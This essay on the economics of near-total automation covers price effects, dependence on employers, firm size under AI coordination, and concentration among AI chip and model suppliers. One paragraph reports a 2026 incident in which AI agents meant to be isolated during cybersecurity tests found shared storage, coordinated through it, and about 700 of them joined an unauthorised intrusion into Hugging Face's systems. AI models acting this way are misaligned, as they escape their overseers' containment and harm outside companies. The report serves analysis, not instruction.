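# If a few firms produced almost everything by machine: prices, competition and dependence on employers

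## The question and the economic terms it needs

Near-total automation means that machines can do almost every task in production at lower cost than people. Economists have argued for about two centuries over how machinery affects people who live on wages, and recent progress in artificial intelligence has revived the argument in an extreme form. The main questions now are what happens to prices when machines make nearly everything, and whether people would come to rely on the few companies that run the machines.

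Businesses are still far from that state at the end of 2026. A quarter of US establishments use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Willison calculated from the same survey, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that the share among firms with 250 or more employees had reached 40.7% by October. Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that 66% of users relied on AI only to help people with their tasks, and that just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

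### Two forecasts that can both come true

The hopeful forecast rests on falling costs. Nearly everything people buy requires paid human work in factories, lorries, shops and accounts offices. If machines do that work for far less, costs fall, firms undercut one another, and prices fall too. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor in OpenAI, predicted in the interview behind Lichtenberg's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026) that by 2040 $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000 income buys today, including housing, education, food and health care. Marc Andreessen, another investor, argued in a post quoted in Landymore's *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages* that a world in which AI crashes wages is "logically, necessarily" one in which productivity soars and prices fall almost to zero. Elon Musk goes further. He argues that people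 want money only for goods and services, so money will stop mattering once machines make more of these than anyone can consume, which he expects by 2036.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in September 2025 that the rich would use AI to replace workers, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", as Fortune reported. A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), gives the same outcome a good chance if nothing changes, but adds that it is hard to predict where the gains will go because that depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices in several markets at once. That caution seems right, because higher output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, larger profits or fewer jobs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists competition, ownership, taxes and collective bargaining among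 the factors that determine the combination.

Khosla holds both of these forecasts, which people usually present as rivals. In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) recounts that Khosla replied to Musk that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and that an earlier essay of Khosla's warns of a small elite that thrives while everyone else faces economic instability. The forecasts are compatible, because cheap goods don't help people whose incomes fall even faster than prices. If each dollar buys ten times as much as it does now, which is Khosla's own figure, someone whose income drops from $100,000 to $5,000 can buy about half of what they could before, and someone with no income can buy nothing that has a price. Andreessen also skips a step in saying "necessarily", since sellers pass lower costs on to buyers only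 if something forces them to.

Dependence is separate from price. A person depends on a company when their outside option is poor. The outside option is the best they can get by refusing the company's offer, such as another job, another shop, savings or a public payment. Low prices do not improve that option and can make it worse. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, traces consumers' possible dependence on the owners of such machines to the machines' higher productivity. If an automated bakery sells bread at a tenth of the old price, the other bakeries in town will close, and customers will no longer be able to go back to them.

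Prices and dependence therefore combine in four ways.

| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low prices** | Dozens of firms sell cheap household robots, and families live partly on dividends from a broad fund. | One company sells nearly all goods close to cost and also pays most people's income. |
| **High prices** | A sole maker overcharges for a new machine, but buyers have savings and their old machines still work. | A sole supplier of automated food and medicine overcharges people who have lost their wages. |

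Tap water is an everyday example of low prices combined with high dependence. It is cheap in most rich countries, but only one company's pipe reaches the house. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pictured intelligence sold as a utility like water or electricity in a "forever deflationary world". The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have formally modelled high prices combined with high dependence. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise the result as a "double harm", in which workers in countries that import AI from monopoly suppliers lose both jobs and purchasing power.

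Even without monopoly, cheap goods would fall short of abundance, because machines cannot make more of some things, such as seafront land. Musk's argument leaves out these scarce assets. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models people who buy an automated good and a good in fixed supply, and who can afford more or less depending on what they own. As automation advances, the total income from owning scarce assets rises if and only if people's real spending on the automated good falls. If households spend less on the automated good as it gets cheaper, they use the savings to bid up the price of scarce assets such as land, and the owners gain. If households buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it grows, the owners lose. Once people have all they want of the automated good, each person's access to the scarce one depends on a weighted average of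 their share of purchasing power and their share of the scarce assets.

### Marx, Keynes and Meade on who owns the machines

Karl Marx gave the best-known early version of this worry. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he argued that machinery in itself makes work easier and goods cheaper, but that its use for profit lengthens the working day and puts people out of work. He also expected low prices to concentrate production in fewer firms, because firms compete by underselling one another and large plants can undersell small ones.

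In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes took a hopeful view of "technological unemployment", which occurs when labour-saving methods outrun the discovery of new uses for labour. He called it a temporary phase of maladjustment. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy people's lingering wish to work. But the essay is about averages. Keynes listed four things that would govern the pace of progress (control of population, the avoidance of war and civil strife, trust in science, and the rate of saving), and did not include who would own the machines.

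James Meade, another British economist, asked that question in lectures in Stockholm, published as *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He observed that people ask what everyone will do with the leisure, when they ought to ask what everyone will do if output per hour is enormous but "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners".

A price guides the use of a resource and also fixes the income of whoever sells it. To guide employers well, a wage has to match what one additional worker adds to output (the marginal product of labour). Automation can raise average output per worker while the marginal product stays the same or falls. Wages then follow the marginal product, and the rest of the output goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Meade had seen an extreme case in Mauritius, a crowded island that depended on sugar, where labour was so plentiful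 that the efficient wage might be close to nothing and nearly all the income would go to a few "sugar barons". He thought automation could turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", with servants waiting on multi-millionaires. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous.

A short formula shows how much hangs on the division between wages and property income. Let *q* be the part of all personal income that people earn by working, *p* the richest group's share of income from property, and *l* the same group's share of earnings. The group's share of total income is then

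*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *l q*

Meade estimated that the 5% of Britons with the highest incomes in 1959 received 66% of all income from property (*p*) and 17% of all income from work (*l*). Work provided roughly 85% of total income at the time (*q*), so the group received 24% of the total. If automation lowered *q* to 75%, the group's share would rise to 29% without any change in ownership. If *q* fell to zero, which near-total automation would approach, the share would be 66%. The calculation holds *p* and *l* constant, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows why property ownership, which is secondary while most income comes from work, becomes the main issue when little does.

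The comparable American figure has moved in the direction Meade feared, though AI is probably not the main cause. Labour's share of output fell to 52.8% in 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in the same article, dates most of the productivity gains behind the decline to before the AI boom.

### Three meanings of concentration

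Meade's argument does not depend on monopoly. He mentioned monopoly in the same lectures as a separate problem that creates a gap between prices and costs, then set it aside. Much of the confusion in the present debate comes from using "concentration" for three situations that can each occur without the others: few firms selling, few firms employing, and few people owning.

The firms in a market with few sellers can still have many owners. A giant listed company may dominate its market and have millions of shareholders, many of them through pension funds, so its profits reach a large part of the public as dividends. Its managers or founder may still make all the decisions. Having few sellers may also have little effect on inequality. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which does very little to the distribution of income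 because carrots bring in so little of it. Concentrated ownership matters for the distribution of income when the assets owned earn a large share of it. In rich countries, capital has historically earned 20–40% of national income, and Trammell argues that this share would approach 100% under full automation.

A firm can face little competition for workers but a lot of competition for customers. The only sawmill in a remote valley may be the only employer there, which gives it power over wages, but it competes with hundreds of other mills to sell planks and has no control over their price. Automation can produce the reverse. A company that supplies most of a country's clothing from unstaffed factories has a lot of power as a seller and almost none as an employer.

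Ownership can also be concentrated while many firms compete. If the same hundred families held all the shares in a thousand companies whose managers still competed for customers, prices could stay close to cost and the income from capital would still go to those families. The Mauritian sugar estates were something like this, since a small group owned them but they sold to a world market. Share ownership today is much wider than that but still very uneven. The top 20% of US earners hold 87% of the shares and mutual funds that Americans own directly, according to Fortune (2026), and 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, according to Trammell. An economy can therefore have millions of shareholders while most people receive almost no income from shares.

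The remedies therefore differ. Breaking up a dominant seller does not by itself give anyone shares in the resulting firms, and giving every citizen shares in a monopoly does not lower its prices.

### Costs, markups and market power

The number of firms that sell a product and the price they charge depend heavily on the kind of costs they face. A fixed cost is one a firm must pay however much it produces. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a company pays a fixed cost of $100 million to train an AI model to prepare tax returns, and then a marginal cost of $1 in computing for each return. If it prepares 100 million returns in a year and has to recover the training cost within that year, its average cost is $2 per return.

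The markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost. At a price of $2, the company has a high markup of 2 but makes no profit. At a price of $1, equal to marginal cost, it would lose the whole $100 million fixed cost. A marginal cost near zero therefore does not mean that prices must end up near zero, because someone has to pay the fixed cost.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level without losing its customers. In the example, $2 is the lowest price at which the company can stay in business. The company would have market power if it could charge $5 and keep its customers because they had nowhere else to go or because moving their records was too much trouble. A high markup therefore suggests market power but does not prove it, particularly in industries with large fixed costs.

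If a second company trains its own model and takes half the customers, each firm spends $100 million on training and $50 million on computing. The same 100 million returns then cost $300 million to prepare instead of $200 million. A market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more is a natural monopoly. Choosing between low cost and competition is awkward in such a market, because the arrangement with the lowest cost also leaves buyers with a single seller.

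In a contestable market, the threat of entry limits what even a single seller can charge. If the seller raised its price much above cost, a newcomer would undercut it and take its customers. The threat is credible only if the newcomer can start quickly and leave without losing what it spent. A town's only removal company is in roughly this position, since anyone can buy vans and sell them again later. The tax company is better protected, because a rival would have to spend $100 million on training before winning its first customer, and could not recover most of that money if the tax company cut its price in response.

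Economists and competition authorities often summarize the number and size of sellers in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. A pure monopoly gives 10,000, the maximum, and a hundred equal firms give 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index is higher for a market with one large firm and many small ones than for a market with the same number of equal firms.

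The index leaves out several things that matter a good deal for an automated economy. It does not measure whether rivals could enter a market, so the removal company scores 10,000, the same as a monopolist whom no rival can challenge. It covers only sales, so it leaves out employers and owners. Analysts also compute it one market at a time. If every market in a country has five equal sellers, the index is 2,000 in each, whether thousands of specialist firms divide the markets among themselves or the same five companies sell everything.

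## Why automated firms might grow larger than firms run by people

A few companies could supply most goods only if something removed the limits that now stop companies from growing. The classic account of those limits starts with why companies exist at all. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, noted that price movements can direct production without any managers, and asked, "why is there any organization?" He answered that markets cost something to use. Dourado's commentary of the same title describes these transaction costs as the cost of discovering the relevant prices and of negotiating contracts that cover whatever might happen. A company avoids many of these costs because a manager can give an employee a new task without negotiating a new contract.

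Coase then asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" The usual answer is that management also costs money, and costs more as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it.

Two people building a software product can both keep the whole design in mind. Twenty people in separate teams spend more of their time in meetings, lose details when they hand over work, and drift towards their own team's goals. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind trace such losses to people's limited attention, knowledge they can't fully put into words, and concern for their careers. Copies of one AI model might avoid these losses because they share the same trained parameters, can pass on a complete record of their work instead of a summary, and can pursue a single objective. The paper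 uses a formal model to examine what would happen to firms, jobs and pay if AI did coordinate better than people.

### Coordination and the best size of a firm

The model separates two abilities. Competence is skill at the work itself, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is skill at working with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the authors' worked example, a "worker" can be a person or a copy of an AI, and

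output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

where *m* is the number of workers, *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its workers' average coordination. The middle factor stands for the gains from dividing up the work, which grow quickly at first and then level off. The last factor combines the help that colleagues give one another with the attention they take up. When *y* is below 1 it shrinks as the firm grows, so at some point it cancels the gains from dividing the work. Output per worker peaks where the two effects balance, at

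*m*\* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, the paper's value for ordinary specialists, the best firm size is 6 workers. It rises to 16.5 at 0.90 and about 57 at 0.97. The same formula gives 174 at 0.99, so the same small improvement adds more workers to the best size as the score approaches 1. Above 1, the last factor in the formula also grows with size, so a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one and there is no best size.

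Competence does not appear in the formula for *m*\*, so the best firm size stays the same even if workers are ten times as skilled and produce ten times as much. The 1.75 is only an illustration, and the paper describes the formula as a little "ad hoc", so the figure of 57 workers is not a forecast. The paper's general results need only weaker assumptions about how output grows with firm size.

A team of people can also outperform an AI that is better than the average person at everything, because its members can make up for each other's weaknesses. Tests of individuals don't measure this advantage. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model combines the two scores using the harmonic mean, which penalises the weaker skill, so each of them alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill,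 so its competence is 5. Six coders together produce 5.0 units each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each.

### Four kinds of AI, and how much each can sell

The example has fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but score 0.97 at coordination. Anyone who doesn't work gets an outside option worth 0.25. Before AI arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. Firms can then run any number of copies of an AI, at a computing cost of 1 per copy. Imas and colleagues compare four levels of AI ability.

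| Type of AI | Best size of an all-AI firm | What happens to the fourteen people |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal AGI:** about as good as the average person at tasks and at coordination | About 7 copies | All keep their jobs. Specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30. |
| **Supercompetent:** better than anyone at every task, but no better at coordination | About 7 copies | Specialists move to a smaller market and earn 0.39. Coordinators work with AI and earn 0.48. |
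| **Supercooperative:** coordination above 1, modest task skills | No limit | Specialists keep their jobs. Some coordinators lose theirs. |
| **Superintelligent:** better than anyone at everything, with coordination above 1 | No limit | Specialists still work in the smaller market. Coordinators are unemployed. |

Specialists lose about nine tenths of their pay in the supercompetent case, although no firm has grown. Even in a model that can produce giant firms, then, wages can be low without them. The last row describes an AI that has only just passed the threshold, and the paper does not cover what happens to jobs if the AI keeps improving.

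Giant firms also need enough customers. The fourteen people can sell in a deep market, where buyers take any quantity at a fixed price, or in a niche market, where nobody wants more than 200 units. In the deep market, a single AI firm makes all the sales once coordination passes 1. In the niche market, it cannot sell enough to benefit from its scale, and firms that employ people survive.

The general version of this result concerns a market that grows without limit. If output rises less than proportionally with size in very large AI firms, each firm's market share shrinks towards zero. If output rises more than proportionally, a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises to its maximum. Even a slight advantage per unit can have this effect. If output grows with the number of copies raised to the power 1.05, a firm that produces a thousand times as much as its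 rival has unit costs about 28% lower, enough to drive the rival out.

Size here means the number of workers and copies. If coordination improves well past the threshold, that number can fall while output is still rising, because the giant firm needs fewer copies to produce all that buyers want.

### Sudden job losses and the value of a small employer

Jobs can disappear slowly or all at once, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. Imas and colleagues illustrate both cases with an outside option of 1, equal to the cost of running a copy of the AI. In the slow case, mixed firms already exist and AI coordination stays at 0.96. As the AI's task skills improve from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker).

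In the sudden case, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. Twelve specialists work in firms without AI, and they are unaffected until coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, the human firms close, and employment drops from twelve to zero. By the formula above, the best size for the AI firms that replace them is only about eleven copies, so employment collapses long before any firm becomes very large.

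Firms that combine people and AI last when the two have complementary skills, because a mixed team then produces more than the average of an all-human team and an all-AI team. Separate firms do better when either people or AI are both more skilled and better at coordinating. As AI improves, an economy can move from the first condition to the second, with unemployment rising slowly for a while and then sharply.

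Wages depend on which employers survive, and even a tiny employer can make a large difference. In another of the paper's examples, people are slightly better than AI at tasks, and a few small human firms operate alongside much larger AI firms. The human firms produce very little of the total, but they are willing to pay for workers' skill, so workers earn more than their outside option. Once AI coordination passes 1, very large AI firms undercut the small ones. The large firms don't hire the workers at the old wage, because people would lower a firm's average coordination, which costs a larger firm more. Pay falls to the outside option, and the size of the fall has little to do with how much the small firms used to sell. This differs from employer power, since no firm in the model pays workers less than they are worth to it.

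Reorganisation can also raise wages. In one simulation, larger firms at first value human coordinators more, and the coordinators' pay rises until further AI progress lowers it.

### Giant firms without monopoly prices

The model's assumptions about competition are its greatest limitation for studying prices. It assumes that every firm breaks even and that no newcomer can enter at a profit. An outsider may propose to replace the whole industry, and existing firms survive only if no such plan could win over every consumer and worker. A single giant firm must therefore charge no more than its average cost, as in a contestable market.

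That assumption is hard to reconcile with a firm that large. If unit costs keep falling with size, a small entrant has higher costs than the incumbent, so a rival would have to start at enormous scale, and the threat of entry is weak. The model explains how one firm could come to make nearly everything in a market, but it assumes away the monopoly prices that such a firm might charge.

It also assumes every firm can rent the same AI at the same cost, so no supplier can overcharge or keep its best model for itself. Imas and colleagues think regulation, competition among AI providers, limits on capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent the extreme result in practice.

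### How well AI agents coordinate now

Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only 39% to 60%. The estimate leaves out speed, a major reason to run many agents at once, so it probably understates the value of using teams of agents.

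In one study, systems of several language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in a set of benchmark workflows, because agents worked toward conflicting goals, lost context when handing over work or checked one another's work badly. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%, and uncoordinated groups amplified early errors up to 17.2 times. Both studies date from 2025 and tested models much weaker than today's.

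Newer but less systematic evidence points the same way. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. He attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents staying competent for longer.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and about 700 of the agents joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination. It was certainly a failure of control, but it does not clearly show that the agents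 were bad at working together, because they organised the intrusion without instructions.

By Coase's reasoning, AI could also make firms smaller. If AI agents make it nearly free to search for suppliers and write contracts, firms have less reason to do things themselves. Shahidi and colleagues (2025), whom Imas and colleagues cite, call the extreme version of this a "Coasean singularity". The effect on firm size therefore depends on whether AI cuts the cost of management faster than the cost of dealing with outsiders.

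### Fixed costs that large firms can spread

Automation can favour large firms even if coordination never improves. Suppose a packing robot costs $1 million a year to run and saves $2 on each box. It pays for itself only in a firm that packs more than 500,000 boxes a year. A firm that packs five million gains $9 million a year and can cut its prices. A rival that packs 300,000 has to keep using workers and loses customers to the larger firm.

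Firooz, Liu and Wang model American manufacturing in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. In their model, robots lower a firm's marginal cost but require a fixed payment each period, so productive firms with large sales are more likely to use them. These firms then grow further, mostly by adding robots, so their share of sales rises more than their share of jobs. Census data for 2016–2018 also show more robot use among larger firms. Robots were used by 5.1% of the largest 1% of firms in an industry, compared with 1.7% of firms somewhat above the middle in size.

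To test the link, the authors compared 12 industries from 2007 to 2018, using data on listed companies. On average, the top 1% of firms in an industry made 31% of its sales. That share was about 5 percentage points higher in industries and years with many more robots per worker (one standard deviation more, on a logarithmic scale). To filter out purely American causes, the authors then used earlier robot adoption in five European countries to predict American adoption, and the estimated difference rose to about 9 points. The top firms' share of employment showed no clear relation to robots in either case.

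This evidence is suggestive but thin. There are only 117 observations on sales, and the gap between the estimates for sales and for employment is not statistically significant. The car industry is missing because too few listed firms were left in it. An industry-wide shock could also have hit Europe and America together. Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023) wrote in an earlier version with the same title that they had established causal effects, but in the later version they warn readers against taking the results as direct evidence of cause.

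*Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner, 2020) uses about 110,000 observations of manufacturing firms in six countries between 2004 and 2013, and tracks the firms over five-year periods. When an industry installed more robots, productivity rose among the fifth of firms that were already the most productive and did not change measurably among the rest. When an industry doubled its robots, sales fell by nearly 3% among the smallest fifth of firms and rose by about 3% among the larger ones.

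A doubling of robots also went with a rise of about 3% in markups at the tenth of firms where they were already highest, and a fall of roughly 1% to 2% at most others. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. The rise disappears under a more flexible method of estimating markups, and it is not statistically significant in estimates that use robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect. If the fall is real, competition from automated rivals squeezed most firms, and at least some of their customers gained.

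Sales also moved towards firms that spend a smaller share of their revenue on labour. The largest fifth of firms paid 16% of their sales to workers, and the smallest fifth paid 28%. Labour's share of sales therefore fell in industries with more robots, even though the average firm's labour share did not. Südekum and colleagues could not observe which firms bought the robots, and their results cover only firms that operated throughout each period.

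In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. They measured this investment by looking for AI skills in employees' résumés. An earlier version of the study put the gain in sales at up to 14.6%, according to Columbia Business School. The gains went mainly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

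Firms that invested in AI grew chiefly by developing new products, and they hired more people as they did so. This kind of growth can lead to companies that sell many different things, which a concentration index calculated separately for each market would not show. The firms made these investments before the current generation of models, when a firm needed its own specialists to use AI at all. Firms can now get much of what those specialists provided through a subscription.

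### What could keep firms small

In the model of Firooz and colleagues, falling robot prices first raise concentration and later reduce it. At first they help the large firms that already use robots. As prices keep falling, robots become profitable for medium-sized firms too, and these firms win back customers from the top 1%. With settings for American manufacturing, the model is still at the stage where cheaper robots raise concentration, and a 40% fall in robot prices explains about half of the increase in sales concentration. Near-total automation would presumably come well after that stage. Data from years when one in twenty of the largest firms had robots may therefore be a poor guide to a time when every firm has them.

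Rented AI could speed this up. A bakery that pays for an AI accountant by the hour has no training cost to recover, so it can benefit at any size. The company that trained the model bears that fixed cost instead, so the pressure towards concentration shifts to AI developers.

A 2026 study by Kim and Koning, cited by Imas and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time and have fewer layers of management. In a 2025 experiment, individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. Both results fit the model's account of an AI that is competent but coordinates poorly. Such an AI lets a firm do more with the same staff but gives it little reason to expand.

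But having few employees is weak evidence that a firm is small. A company with five employees and five thousand AI agents could dominate its market and still look tiny in employment statistics. Imas and colleagues recommend that statisticians count a firm's rented computing along with its staff. Lean start-ups make entry cheaper, which helps competition, but headcounts are not enough to tell whether they limit the largest firms' share of sales.

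### Efficiency or market power

Concentration was rising before AI, and economists disagree about why. It increased in more than three quarters of American industries over about two decades, according to research that Südekum and his co-authors summarise in a column for the economics site VoxEU. The possible causes they list include weak antitrust enforcement, competition from imports, and technology that mostly benefits the best firms.

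*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and colleagues, gives the best-known efficiency-based explanation of why a few firms come to dominate a market. Tougher competition or new technology can move customers to the most productive firms, which then take most of the market, so on this view concentration can be a sign that competition is working. These firms need less labour for each dollar of sales, so labour's share of income falls as they grow.

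Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger focused on market power in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020). They estimated that the average American markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Most of the increase came from high-markup firms gaining market share, so the two papers describe much the same shift in sales, but they differ on whether customers moved to better firms or to firms they could not easily avoid.

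Much of the dispute concerns measurement, because no company publishes its marginal cost. Economists infer the markup from an input that firms can adjust freely, such as materials:

markup = (percentage rise in output from 1% more materials) ÷ (materials' share of sales)

If 1% more materials yields 0.6% more output, and materials cost half the firm's sales revenue, the markup is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. The result depends on which costs count as adjustable. James Traina showed in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) that the increase in American markups is much smaller if spending on marketing and management counts too. Most data sets also record sales in money rather than physical units, so a firm that raises its prices appears to produce more, which can bias the estimate. Südekum and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own figures.

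Automation makes markups even harder to interpret, because it replaces wages with fixed costs, and a higher markup may only cover those costs. Südekum and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the cost of capital, as well as wages and materials, from sales. Profits as a share of sales still rose slightly at the most profitable firms in industries that added robots, so fixed costs don't explain the whole pattern.

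National figures can also give a wrong idea of how much choice buyers have. When a national chain opens in a town with two local shops, its national share rises, but the town's shoppers gain a third option. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that concentration in many American industries had risen nationally and fallen locally. The difference between national and local concentration matters less for goods people order online from anywhere, which might be more common in an automated economy.

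The two explanations can both be right. In Firooz and colleagues' model, large firms are more productive and face customers who are less sensitive to price, so they charge higher markups. When cheaper robots shift sales to these firms, average productivity and average markups both rise. A tax on robots would restrain markups but lose some of the productivity gain. With the numbers used in the model, that gain is worth slightly more than the harm from higher markups, and the best policy is a subsidy of about 0.6% of the robots' value once transition costs are counted.

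## Competition among AI suppliers and their move into customers' industries

A thousand bakeries can compete for customers and still all rent their AI from the same three companies. If those companies raise their prices, costs go up for every bakery, and also for the mills, delivery firms and oven makers. Buyers can usually avoid an overpriced product by buying something else, but under near-total automation the price of AI would be part of the price of almost everything else too.

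Suppose AI accounts for half the cost of everything a country produces. If a sole AI supplier raised its price by 20%, costs across the economy would rise by about 10%. By contrast, most households would barely notice if a carrot monopolist doubled the price of carrots.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examine the market for foundation models, which developers train once at great expense and then adapt to many uses. If such models could do any mental work, and physical work through robots, their market "would be the entire economy". They expect the companies that control these models to gain political and social power as well. A company that can cut off a hospital or a ministry from its AI has power over that institution even if it charges a low price.

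### Chips, data centres, models and applications

A bakery that uses AI relies on four layers of suppliers. They provide the chips that do the computing, the data centres that house and power the chips, the models that run on the chips, and the applications that turn a model into a product such as an accounting assistant.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The estimate is old and leaves out the AI chips that Google designs for itself, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower. Nvidia depends on three makers of memory and on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI chips took 9% of the output of one of TSMC's advanced processes in 2025 and are projected to take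 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for that capacity, which a newcomer could not quickly match.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Challenging their lead is expensive. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were on course to invest $610 billion in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier.

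Anthropic had 40% of business customers' spending on AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to figures that Brookings cites from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770, a little below that of four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantial sellers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

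Open-weight models have far more suppliers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies with models there rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, mostly because of open-weight newcomers. The number of companies that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90.

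The market for AI coding tools, one of the first large markets for AI applications, is also concentrated, but less so than the market for models. Brookings reports that GitHub Copilot (Microsoft), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Cursor (a start-up) have roughly equal shares and together hold over 70%. Anthropic competes with Cursor, which has also been one of its best customers.

### The case for concentration

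Korinek and Vipra write that training a foundation model has a large fixed cost, adapting it to a trade has a smaller one, and running it is cheap. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that training costs at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, they increase eightyfold in five years.

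One general model can check computer code, plan holidays and give health advice. Its developer spreads the training cost over all these uses, while a rival that trains its own model for a single trade has to recover the cost from that trade alone.

Higher training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up. The market can then support at most six developers. If the $10 billion triples while the $60 billion doubles, it can support at most four. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

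The leading firms also have an advantage in data and staff. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while other developers face growing restrictions. According to a 2024 study that the paper cites, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace such material with AI-generated data. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so newcomers have to pay more to attract them.

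A market tips when a company's lead helps it win still more customers, until one or a few firms have nearly all of them. Digital platforms tipped partly because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. This effect is weak for AI models, since one person gains little when a stranger also uses ChatGPT. User data can improve a model and attract more users, but Korinek and Vipra thought this data was not the main source of a model's quality.

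That may be changing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on live user feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply to such arguments that business customers usually keep the most useful data, and their contracts tend to forbid developers from training on it. They concede that coding may be an exception.

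Vertical integration can add to these advantages. A company that owns both data centres and models can favour its own model or deny computing power to a competitor. Integration can also lower prices, because two separate companies may each add a markup, while an integrated company adds only one.

Korinek and Vipra were describing a future risk, since competition was fierce when they wrote. OpenAI had a large technical lead at the time of their first draft in 2023, but by November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

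### The case for cheap, interchangeable models

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe model developers as caught between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers that are near-monopolies. A company whose software calls a model sends text and gets text back, so it may need to change only a setting to switch supplier. If leading developers raised prices together, many customers could move to cheaper open-weight models. MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

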